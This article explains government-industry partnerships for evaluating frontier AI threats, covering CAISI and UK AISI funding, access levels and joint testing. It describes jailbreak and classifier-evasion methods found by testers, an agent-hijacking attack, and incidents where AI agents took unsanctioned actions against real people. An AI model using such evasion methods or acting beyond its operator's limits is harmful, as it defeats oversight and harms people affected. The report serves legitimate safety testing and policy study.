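# Public-private partnership for AI threat evaluation and countermeasures

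## What do threat evaluation and countermeasures mean?

In a public-private partnership for AI threat evaluation and countermeasures, governments and technology companies jointly assess what harm the most advanced artificial intelligence could do and prepare defences against it. Governments are responsible for national security, but they need help from frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These few private companies, the best known of which are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, own the models and employ most of the people who know how to test them. In return, the companies want things such as legal certainty and electricity. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office in the Commerce Department, and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) do most of the government testing.

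In December 2024 the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, published a plan for such a partnership. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) observed that "AI safety" had come to mean checking private firms' products. It argued that governments should also prepare for "what the worst people in the world might do" with the most advanced models. Philip Zelikow is a historian and former diplomat, and his co-authors included Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google, and Jason Matheny, who then led the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much work for the US government.

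### Testing a product, evaluating a threat

Threat evaluation means finding out what harm the most advanced AI could cause if capable adversaries used it or if humans lost control of it. Product safety evaluation means testing whether a company's own model, with its safeguards, is safe enough to release. The two are easy to confuse because the same staff may do both on the same model in the same week.

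CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) provides a cyber example. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning that its Chinese developer, Z.ai, published the trained parameters so anyone can run or alter it. Some of CAISI's tests examined the model's safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to prevent misuse. The testers sent GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious requests, and it refused most of them. They also gave it ten tasks that required it to develop an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to carry out an attack. None of these tasks stated a malicious purpose, and the model never refused. Both results are part of product safety evaluation because they show how the model behaves as its developer released it.

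CAISI also measured how well the models could attack software, using ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that repairs it, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the percentage of possible successes the model achieves, which range from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, compared with 38.1 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI tested versions of the American models with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, because refusals would have hidden the models' skill.

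That is much closer to threat evaluation, but it still falls short. CAISI tested only models that still had the refusals their developers had trained into them, and a serious adversary would remove those refusals. The scores are probably best read as a lower bound on what the models can do. Raising that bound takes elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to draw out the most a model can do.

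The gap is clearer in biology. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a set of sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more often and in more detail than the American models in the comparison. But the test recorded only whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct. A model could do badly on the test by readily giving detailed but wrong answers, even though these would be of little use to anyone planning an attack.

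A threat evaluation would start from what an attacker might do. Zelikow and colleagues give the example of someone who further trains an open model on virology publications to make it a better tutor for making biological weapons. They want testers to do the same before a model is released, by stripping its safeguards, retraining it on data that adversaries might use, and seeing what results. Testers would then measure how much further a person gets with the model than without it, which evaluators call uplift. Methods for measuring uplift are still unsettled. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, is accepting public comments on a draft guide to measuring it until February 22, 2027.

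### Countermeasures and preparedness

A countermeasure is anything made to blunt an identified threat, such as a software patch, a misuse filter, a detection method or a vaccine. Zelikow and colleagues think the people who study a threat usually also know best how to counter it. Their model is vaccine research, where scientists have to work with dangerous pathogens, and sometimes create them, which is why they use costly high-containment laboratories. Something similar may hold for AI. When a model builds a working exploit in the ExploitBench tests, for example, defenders can learn from it which flaw to close first.

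According to the essay, countermeasures will probably also depend on advanced AI, so the companies' help matters at this stage too. The essay adds that the work may need data that only governments hold, such as classified intelligence, law enforcement records or readings from government sensors. Governments and companies would then need each other to combine that data with a very expensive commercial model, perhaps by training the model on it.

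Preparedness is broader than countermeasures and covers whatever helps a society cope with a danger that gets past them or that nobody has specified in advance. A patch for a flaw in a hospital's software is a countermeasure, while the hospital's ability to keep treating patients when its network is down is preparedness. Zelikow and colleagues say less about preparedness than about the other two tasks, but they warn that AI will make unskilled hackers more productive and that the United States remains poorly prepared for biological dangers despite the COVID-19 pandemic. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists situational awareness, policy agility and incident response as the capacities that a government needs (CNAS, 2025). By that division, threat evaluation is part of preparedness because it provides much of the situational awareness.

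### The argument of the Hoover essay

Zelikow and colleagues start from two threats that they think the US government must be formally responsible for evaluating. One is hostile use of the best available models by the worst people and governments in the world. They include strategic surprise in this threat. A hostile state might develop AI by methods quite unlike those of any company in the free world, and testing those companies' products would not reveal it.

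The other threat is loss of control of a highly capable model that is misaligned, meaning it pursues ends its makers did not intend. In 2024 this was mostly theoretical, but by October 2026 it was concrete enough for three US agencies to define. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency use the term "control incident" for cases where AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits their operator set. If an outsider has hijacked the agent with planted text, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so the two threats differ in who, if anyone, gave the instructions. A real case had already occurred at UK AISI, whose *Incident Report* describes how agents in a routine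 cyber test in July 2026 took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations after the testers had given them access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters.

The essay then describes two scopes of work. The narrower one concerns the misuse of known products. According to the essay, evaluators should assume that people will misuse a model and test it accordingly, but they should also consider the risk alongside the benefits, as societies did with steam engines, railways and aircraft. Democratic government, informed by the evaluators, should decide how to balance the two. Public institutes need not repeat every test that a company runs, but they should be able to judge the quality of the companies' work, since companies "should not grade their own homework". The institutes should also turn what they learn into voluntary guidance. This guidance could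 later support safe harbours, rules that limit a company's legal liability if it follows a stated practice.

The wider scope covers tools that no company has built. Adversaries can design their own models and train them on their own military, criminal or sensor data. To understand what such models could do, the paper argues, someone on the defending side will have to build and test AI specifically for its capacity to do terrible harm, under strict government security rules. The paper calls this work morally challenging but necessary, partly because people who have built such AI know what signs to look for when others try. Companies have little reason to do this unasked, because it will probably not be profitable and they lack the secret intelligence about what adversaries are doing.

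How much of the danger falls under this wider scope depends on how far ahead the cooperating companies are. The essay argued that Americans were too complacent about this, and later evidence mostly supports that view. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the Chinese model's overall capabilities as equal to those of an OpenAI model released six months earlier, and its cyber capabilities as equal to those of an Anthropic model only four months older. An attacker who downloads GLM-5.2 needs nobody's permission and leaves no record with any American company, so even thorough testing of American products will not reveal what that attacker is doing.

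The authors want governments to start by building a "base camp", a defensive capability that can at least evaluate the worst dangers and set the most urgent countermeasures in motion. The summit in this mountaineering metaphor is artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean systems that reach or exceed the upper limits of human ability across all or most kinds of thinking. They leave open the separate question of whether governments should push towards AGI, or push companies to do so, and take no position on how near it is. They argue only that the base camp is worth having regardless, and they called for massive action on it in 2025.

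Separating defence from the pursuit of AGI is useful politically, since people who disagree about AGI can still agree on defence. The separation is less clear in practice, because the defensive effort needs access to the most advanced models, and the companies that make them are pursuing AGI. A government that pays to keep those companies at the frontier also funds part of that pursuit. The paper acknowledges this overlap, noting that governments have an interest in the profitability of the companies they rely on and that the defensive effort may simply follow a push towards AGI that others make.

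Zelikow and colleagues see no prospect that public institutions will match the companies' capital, workforce and institutional knowledge. They therefore conclude that private companies working with governments will have to do most of the work, though governments should build up their own laboratories and expertise so that they are not helpless. They want a public body to act as an intermediary, working inside and outside the companies, protecting their secrets and reporting to government. They do not propose creating a new body, because two civilian institutes were already candidates, and they were reluctant to second-guess the decision in Washington and London to leave these institutes in the lead.

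### The two institutes

The British and American AI safety institutes both date from November 2023, when the British government hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The British institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, has tested frontier systems since that month, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American namesake, housed at NIST, came out of an executive order by President Joe Biden, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

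In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic became the first companies to sign testing agreements with the US institute. The American and British governments also agreed that their institutes would work together, and on December 18 AISI announced a joint pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model. At the time of the Hoover paper, the partnership consisted of two very new offices, a few voluntary agreements and a small number of completed tests.

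Both institutes changed their names in 2025. The British government replaced "Safety" with "Security". On June 3 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for regulation. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the centre's main role as largely unchanged. If anything, the new task list moved it towards threat evaluation by emphasising the assessment of foreign AI systems and the search for hidden malicious behaviour in them. Britain's AISI, meanwhile, reported a new research partnership with Google DeepMind, and closer work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian developer, under broader agreements between those companies and the British government.

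On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. A government spokesperson told Axios for *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued in revised form. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted these five companies as the entire American frontier, which leaves out Meta.

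White House officials had CAISI take the announcement down within weeks. In June, while the administration was implementing Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity, they also asked the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Testing continued, two people familiar with the centre told Transformer for *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Some assessments still came out. The GLM-5.2 assessment was published on July 17, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents a joint test of another Chinese model, whose developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish its weights by July 27.

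In late September 2026 Donald Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence". In AI research the phrase normally means a system that surpasses human intellect in every domain, but the order's definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, simply refers back to the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. As a result of the order, CAISI had become CAISSI by mid-October. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties close to those of June 2025, including voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assessments of adversaries' systems.

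CAISI's standing is less secure than that list suggests. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), reported on November 8 that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. The centre still issues guidance, and in October it published voluntary practices for handling control incidents, written with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

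## Why can governments not keep pace on their own?

Zelikow and colleagues based their plan on the belief that public institutions would not catch up with the companies' money, staff and expertise. The funding gap has widened since 2024. How much that matters depends on what a government wants to do itself. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, testing one costs far less, and judging tests a company has already run costs still less. The case for depending on companies rests mostly on the cost of training.

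### Money, staff and computing power

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the combined capital spending that five American companies plan for 2026 at up to $828 billion. Amazon plans $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which owns xAI, up to $88 billion. By comparison, the United States will spend roughly $1 trillion on defence this fiscal year.

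The $828 billion overstates the gap somewhat, because many of the new data centres will mostly serve customers rather than train models. A single developer's spending is a better guide. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) puts the centre's working budget at about $15 million, because CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. The five companies plan to spend $15 million about every ten minutes.

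Britain's AISI reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In July 2026, Transformer calculated that it had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of CAISI. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the British government announced another £120 million ($161 million) for the institute in October. The announcement gave no period for the money. The amount is half of the £240 million that Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported for the institute in June 2025.

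The difference between the two institutes may already affect results. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. This is weak evidence, since CAISI may report its findings privately. Still, it suggests that a public tester's results can depend on sums far too small to matter to a frontier developer.

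American politicians seem to agree that CAISI needs more money, but not on how much. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise its funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, in a budget that would also cut NIST's laboratories from $844 million to $729 million. A House bill would give the centre $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July that CAISI needed closer to $100 million, but he had already withdrawn an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would require.

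Pay is one part of the staffing problem. IFP bases its cost estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and notes that paying senior researchers more would require special authority. At the July hearing Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more at a company. He wants an organisation that can attract them for "tours of duty". Even a much higher government salary would not include company shares, which can be worth a great deal to someone who joined a frontier developer early.

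Collin Burns, an Anthropic researcher, gave up valuable stock and moved across the country to lead CAISI in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. The White House pushed him out after four days. His replacement resigned within months, the Associated Press reported. Anyone considering a similar move would have to worry about job security as well as pay. CAISI still has some very strong people, including Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions. So the government can recruit a few first-rate researchers who care about the work, but it would struggle to recruit the hundreds that a frontier developer employs.

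Governments are just as far behind in computing power. By January 2026 the British government had committed over £2 billion (about $2.7 billion) to public computing, including up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, according to DSIT (2026), the department that houses UK AISI. That commitment runs over several years and equals a little over a quarter of what Anthropic spent in three months. UK AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of these machines, and the government has promised it dedicated computing time. But start-ups want the same machines, and more than 200 applicants asked for over 67 million hours of chip time in the first three months of one scheme, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026).

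### Training, testing and judging

Kiplinger's *The Risks of an AI Bubble* reports that a new model can cost $1 billion to develop and quotes an estimate by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $60 billion. IFP calculates that CAISI would receive $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its budget on it as Britain spends on its own institute. That would still be too little to develop one $1 billion model. A government would also have to acquire the know-how, much of which companies keep secret from one another, and repeat the spending each time more advanced models appeared.

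To estimate the cost of testing, IFP listed the tasks that the Trump administration has given CAISI, talked to people at leading evaluation organisations and worked out how many staff each task would take, at about $350,000 per person including overheads. A limited version of the centre, able to run basic evaluations, would cost $26 million a year. A version equipped for all its tasks would cost $84 million, about the price of one F-35 fighter. The largest item is developing evaluations and standards, at $24.6 million. Running the evaluations and monitoring the field would cost $13.7 million.

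IFP sets computing at only 8% of the cost of staff and overheads. For the equipped version, that is between $5 million and $6 million, which Anthropic spends in a little over an hour.

IFP's estimate is probably too low. In July 2026, UK AISI warned that cheap tests can understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An AI agent with more computing power can make more attempts and work for longer, so a test that stops early may record a failure where a well-funded attacker would have succeeded. IFP also assumes that a finished test can run for many years before it needs major changes, which looks optimistic because new models often outgrow old tests.

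But the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were badly wrong. If computing cost as much as staff and overheads combined, IFP's equipped centre would need about $150 million a year. Any rich country could afford that, and the United States could afford several times as much. A lack of resources is therefore a weak argument that governments cannot do the testing themselves. The large exception is the model itself, which the tester needs and the company owns.

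Judging other people's tests takes very little computing power, but it can be slow. A reviewer has to decide whether the company asked the right questions, tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities and read the results correctly. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed only because the question was faulty. Since companies are already good at measuring general capabilities, IFP assigns few CAISI staff to this, though it thinks CAISI should still run and review such tests as an independent evaluator.

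A government could check AI companies' threat evaluations with a few dozen people if they were good enough, but people learn to judge tests by running them. Someone who has never spent weeks trying to get a model to break into a network will probably not notice that a company gave up too soon. So even a public institute that only checks the companies' work has to do a fair amount of testing itself, and it has to hire from the same small pool of people as the companies.

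### What happens as capability gets cheaper

A small budget buys more AI capability every year. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a set of model runs that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two.

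The rate at which AI prices fall varies a lot with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that prices fall by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites work on the average cost of obtaining a correct answer, which fell about 24-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only about threefold on a harder one. It is clear enough that the cost of a cyberattack will fall too, but it may not fall at the average rate for benchmarks.

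A public tester with CAISI's budget can cheaply rerun last year's tests on every new open-weight model, and can repeat each test often enough to see how reliable the result is. It can also afford to imitate a criminal group that has a modest budget, which may be enough for many threat evaluations.

The criminal group benefits from the same fall in price. Most criminals cannot afford an attack that needs $1 million of computing, but many could afford one that needs $6,000. They may also be able to run a model themselves instead of renting one from a company that could notice what they are doing. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. That finding is based on measures of general knowledge, reasoning and users' preferences, so the lag may be longer for a skill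 such as breaking into a defended network.

Falling prices probably help attackers more than testers. An attacker needs only one good enough capability and can wait until it is cheap. A tester has to examine the newest models, which are still expensive and where spending more still reveals more. Its one advantage is that it can pay a high price now to learn which capabilities will be cheap next year. A public institute that can afford only cheap tests gives up this advantage and may learn of a danger at about the same time as the people who want to exploit it. This is a better argument for a larger testing budget than any comparison with company spending.

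### What governments have that companies lack

Companies cannot do all of this alone either. Checking whether a model's answers about biological weapons are correct takes expert knowledge of such weapons. Government has much of that expertise, along with the classified information needed to use it. CAISI did not attempt this check when it tested GLM-5.2. IFP expects CAISI to develop its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers with agencies such as the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories.

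Intelligence agencies can also see activity that developers cannot, such as work in a hostile state's laboratory or a criminal group's use of a downloaded model on its own machines. A company can study how its own customers misuse its models, and some do this well, but without knowledge of these other threats its testers have to guess which attacks deserve the most work. Governments can also vet staff, investigate espionage and, where the law allows, compel companies to cooperate.

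In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that the US government buys heavily from an industry whose technology it "cannot replicate" and would find hard to give up. He reads the national security memorandum that Donald Trump signed on June 5, 2026 as an attempt to manage this dependence. Under the memorandum, agencies are to sign up several rival suppliers quickly so that no single company becomes a choke point. They are also to build their own means of testing, including a dedicated test range with the staff and computing power to run it. The administration has thus decided to buy its models but own the testing of them, which is roughly the division that the costs favor.

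### The case for a public frontier capability

Some people would go further and have the state train frontier models itself. The most convincing argument for this is that the United States could pay for it. A $1 billion model would take about 0.1% of annual American defence spending, and a $60 billion data centre about 6%. A government could train one very good model without matching what five companies spend on serving the whole world. At least for Washington, not matching private capital is a political choice, although Zelikow and colleagues say public institutions have no prospect of doing so. Britain is closer to a hard limit, since one such data centre would cost more than twenty times its entire commitment to public computing.

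A state-run project would also solve problems that no contract fully solves. Officials could train a model on classified data without handing that data to a company, and could build the deliberately dangerous systems that companies have little reason to build. No supplier could switch the model off or forbid a particular use. The June memorandum is meant to give the government some of this control by requiring that no company be able to disable or materially alter a system in service without the government's approval. Britain has an extra reason to worry about depending on suppliers, because most frontier developers are American. Kanishka Narayan, its AI minister, said in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) that the country could not risk relying entirely on technology built overseas.

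Private money may not last, either. Four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count spent more on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. On October 30 the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because investors worried about this spending. If investors lost patience, a government with no capability of its own could find that its main partner had stopped training new models.

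A government that nationalised an AI developer could quickly gain its models and data centres, but the staff could leave. Zelikow and colleagues stress that the best researchers are scarce and come from many countries, and that enough of them must believe their work makes many countries safer rather than serving the interests of one. Nationalisation would make that much harder to believe, and rival companies would be ready to hire those who left. Allies might also be slower to share secrets with a laboratory owned by the US government.

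A state that nationalised an AI developer would also have to pay its costs. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs are running at close to $40 billion a year, and Kiplinger notes that data centres need new chips every four to six years. The nationalised developer would have to get this money from a legislature that currently gives CAISI $10 million.

The essay's case against nationalisation relies heavily on American precedent. Zelikow and colleagues cite railways, electricity, telecommunications and aerospace, where governments mostly formed partnerships and let private firms prosper if they performed. But the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a state project, although private contractors built and ran much of it. The argument from staff and running costs is stronger, and is probably enough to rule out nationalisation as a way of keeping up. It is a weaker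 argument against coercing private firms. Zelikow and colleagues advise only against relying too much on "blunt coercion", and elsewhere they set out at length the legal powers a president could use to commandeer chips and computing time.

A new state-run frontier project would avoid the shock of a seizure but would start years behind, with the same hiring problem. There is a much stronger case for a smaller project, such as a national laboratory that can run expensive tests, add classified data to existing models and retrain open-weight ones. Zelikow and colleagues also support this kind of investment. Such a laboratory would probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year rather than tens of billions, and it would leave the government with skilled people and working machines if a partner failed or refused to help.

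The American and British governments are both funding public AI research, but little of the money goes to threat evaluation. Washington has pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science, although total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The National Science Foundation is opening a centre to give more researchers access to computing power (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will work on detecting biological threats, is closer to what the essay described. The government is putting £100 million into the lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

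## What access do government evaluators need from developers?

A government can hire testers and buy computing time, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model, switch off its safeguards and explain how they work. So far, the large American developers have done this under voluntary agreements. How much they share largely determines whether government testers can evaluate a threat or only try the product as an ordinary user would.

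*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* divides access into three levels. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) wrote it for a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. The taskforce drew on 39 experts from developers, evaluation firms, government and civil society.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
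| Black-box | Can send prompts and read the answers, with only basic documentation | Basic outside checks and a search for some weaknesses |
| Grey-box | Can also see some of the model's internal workings, train it further on chosen data, and read detailed documents on its training and safeguards | Better elicitation and a more thorough search for weaknesses |
| White-box | Has the trained parameters (the weights), the training data, the developer's own test results and its security design | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk |

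An evaluator with black-box access can try only a limited number of prompts, may choose them badly and can easily misjudge why the model behaved as it did. If a model gives no useful help with a dangerous virus, it could lack the knowledge, have been trained to refuse or have its answers blocked by a separate filter. Only a lack of knowledge would reassure anyone worried about the weights being stolen. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but Hurel and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how much is sufficient.

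### Before the model is released

A joint evaluation begins when the developer tells the government roughly when a model is coming and what it may be able to do. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 for the US government before launching it in June, according to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), one of the safety documents that companies publish with new models. At the government's request, OpenAI first released the model only to a small group of trusted partners. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI warned publicly that the model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, at which a model can attack well-defended systems without human guidance.

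Testers who get no such warning have to use the tests they already have. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that UK AISI needed five months to design, build and secure its hardest cyber test. Even the 30-day window in Executive Order 14409 would be far too short for that. A few weeks' notice helps a public institute free up staff and machines, but it needs a much earlier idea of where capabilities are heading to have the right test ready.

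Early access gives the developer time to act on what the testers find. Testers who receive a model only at launch can still find weaknesses, but by then attackers can look for the same ones. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, so it had less than a week to make any changes.

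A developer can also withhold early access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, which limited the immediate danger, but the generally available Claude Fable 5.1 has the same underlying model. Anthropic had allowed UK AISI to test the previous version, Mythos 5, and neither side has publicly explained the change.

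Testers also need a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI such versions. Without one, testers cannot tell whether the model is incapable of a harmful task or its filters are blocking it. Testers can also compare the unguarded version's complete harmful answers with the fragments that get past a filter, to judge whether those fragments would help an attacker.

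The next step is elicitation, and developers can help with it by lifting usage limits and sharing the set-ups that work best in their own tests. Otherwise, a low score may reflect the limits of the testers' software more than those of the model. The retraining that Zelikow and colleagues called for is the most demanding form of elicitation, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned it when describing the access they gave the two governments in 2025.

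### The joint work of 2025

On September 12, 2025, both companies published accounts of their work with CAISI and UK AISI. These accounts remain the most detailed public description of what happens after a government tester receives a model. Most of the work concerned safeguards, so it was product safety evaluation, but a threat evaluation would need many of the same arrangements.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting around a model's safeguards that work across many questions. OpenAI gave them prototypes of the safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and versions of the models with some guardrails removed. They could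 also read the step-by-step reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger, and OpenAI switched off individual protections so they could examine the others separately.

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering or how it enforced its policies, and others led it to retrain the classifiers that detect harmful content. Several problems came from how OpenAI had configured the product, which let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, so testers who examined only the model would have missed them.

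Knowing the details of the safeguards saves testers from searching blindly, but it makes the results harder to interpret. OpenAI notes that real attackers cannot read its monitors' reasoning, and that it had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Some of the failures UK AISI found would therefore be much harder for an outsider to find. By the end of the work, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished. To learn how long an outsider would need, a government would have to run a separate test without the inside information.

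Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access. Both institutes tested several versions of the company's classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic supplied models ranging from unprotected to fully guarded, so testers could develop an attack on an easy target and then adapt it to harder ones. Testers could also see the classifier's score for each attempt and use it to judge whether they were getting closer to a successful attack.

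The testers found that false context could mislead the classifiers and that disguised or broken-up content could evade them. They also built an automated system that repeatedly refined a weak attack into a strong one. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually. One universal jailbreak exposed a problem in the design, so the company restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack.

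CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a person's behalf, shows why testers need time to follow up on their first findings. CAISI found two new security flaws, but at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it combined them with a method of hijacking the agent and got the whole attack to work about half the time. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report.

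Frequent contact with the developer's engineers made this kind of work faster. OpenAI's teams met UK AISI's roughly once a week and built special configurations in response to early results. Anthropic kept daily channels open during critical phases. Engineers can tell testers which weaknesses they already know about and whether an odd result comes from a fault in the test set-up. Testers who can only submit a report at the end will waste time on dead ends, and the developer may not be able to reproduce their findings.

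The testers' reports also have to reach the rest of government. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across the US government who give feedback on its evaluations. CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified environments. If the reports were not shared across government, a developer could still fix a filter, but officials would not learn what the model could do without it.

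After a developer makes a fix, the testers try again. UK AISI and OpenAI repeated this cycle many times. Without retesting, nobody outside the company would know whether a fix had blocked a type of attack or only the reported example. Repeated testing also shows whether safeguards are improving. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

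Testing has to continue after release because developers keep changing their products and attackers keep inventing new methods. CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, but attacked the released version. Government testers found weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers before and after deployment.

The companies wrote these accounts about themselves and had a strong incentive to present the partnership as a success. They don't say how many weaknesses remained open, and the only repair time they give is one business day for ChatGPT Agent. Still, both governments support the main points. NIST credited CAISI's work with concrete security improvements at both companies, and AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* called the in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards, necessary for the work.

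### UK AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which UK AISI published on December 1, 2026, is a much clearer example of threat evaluation. It reports how three OpenAI models performed on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted way in. UK AISI built the network with SpecterOps, an American security company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target.

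According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login details. The testers told it to take administrative control of the part of the network that held the fictional company's research, and gave it no hints. To do this, the models had to study unfamiliar systems, form theories about how they might fail, test those theories and build their own tools.

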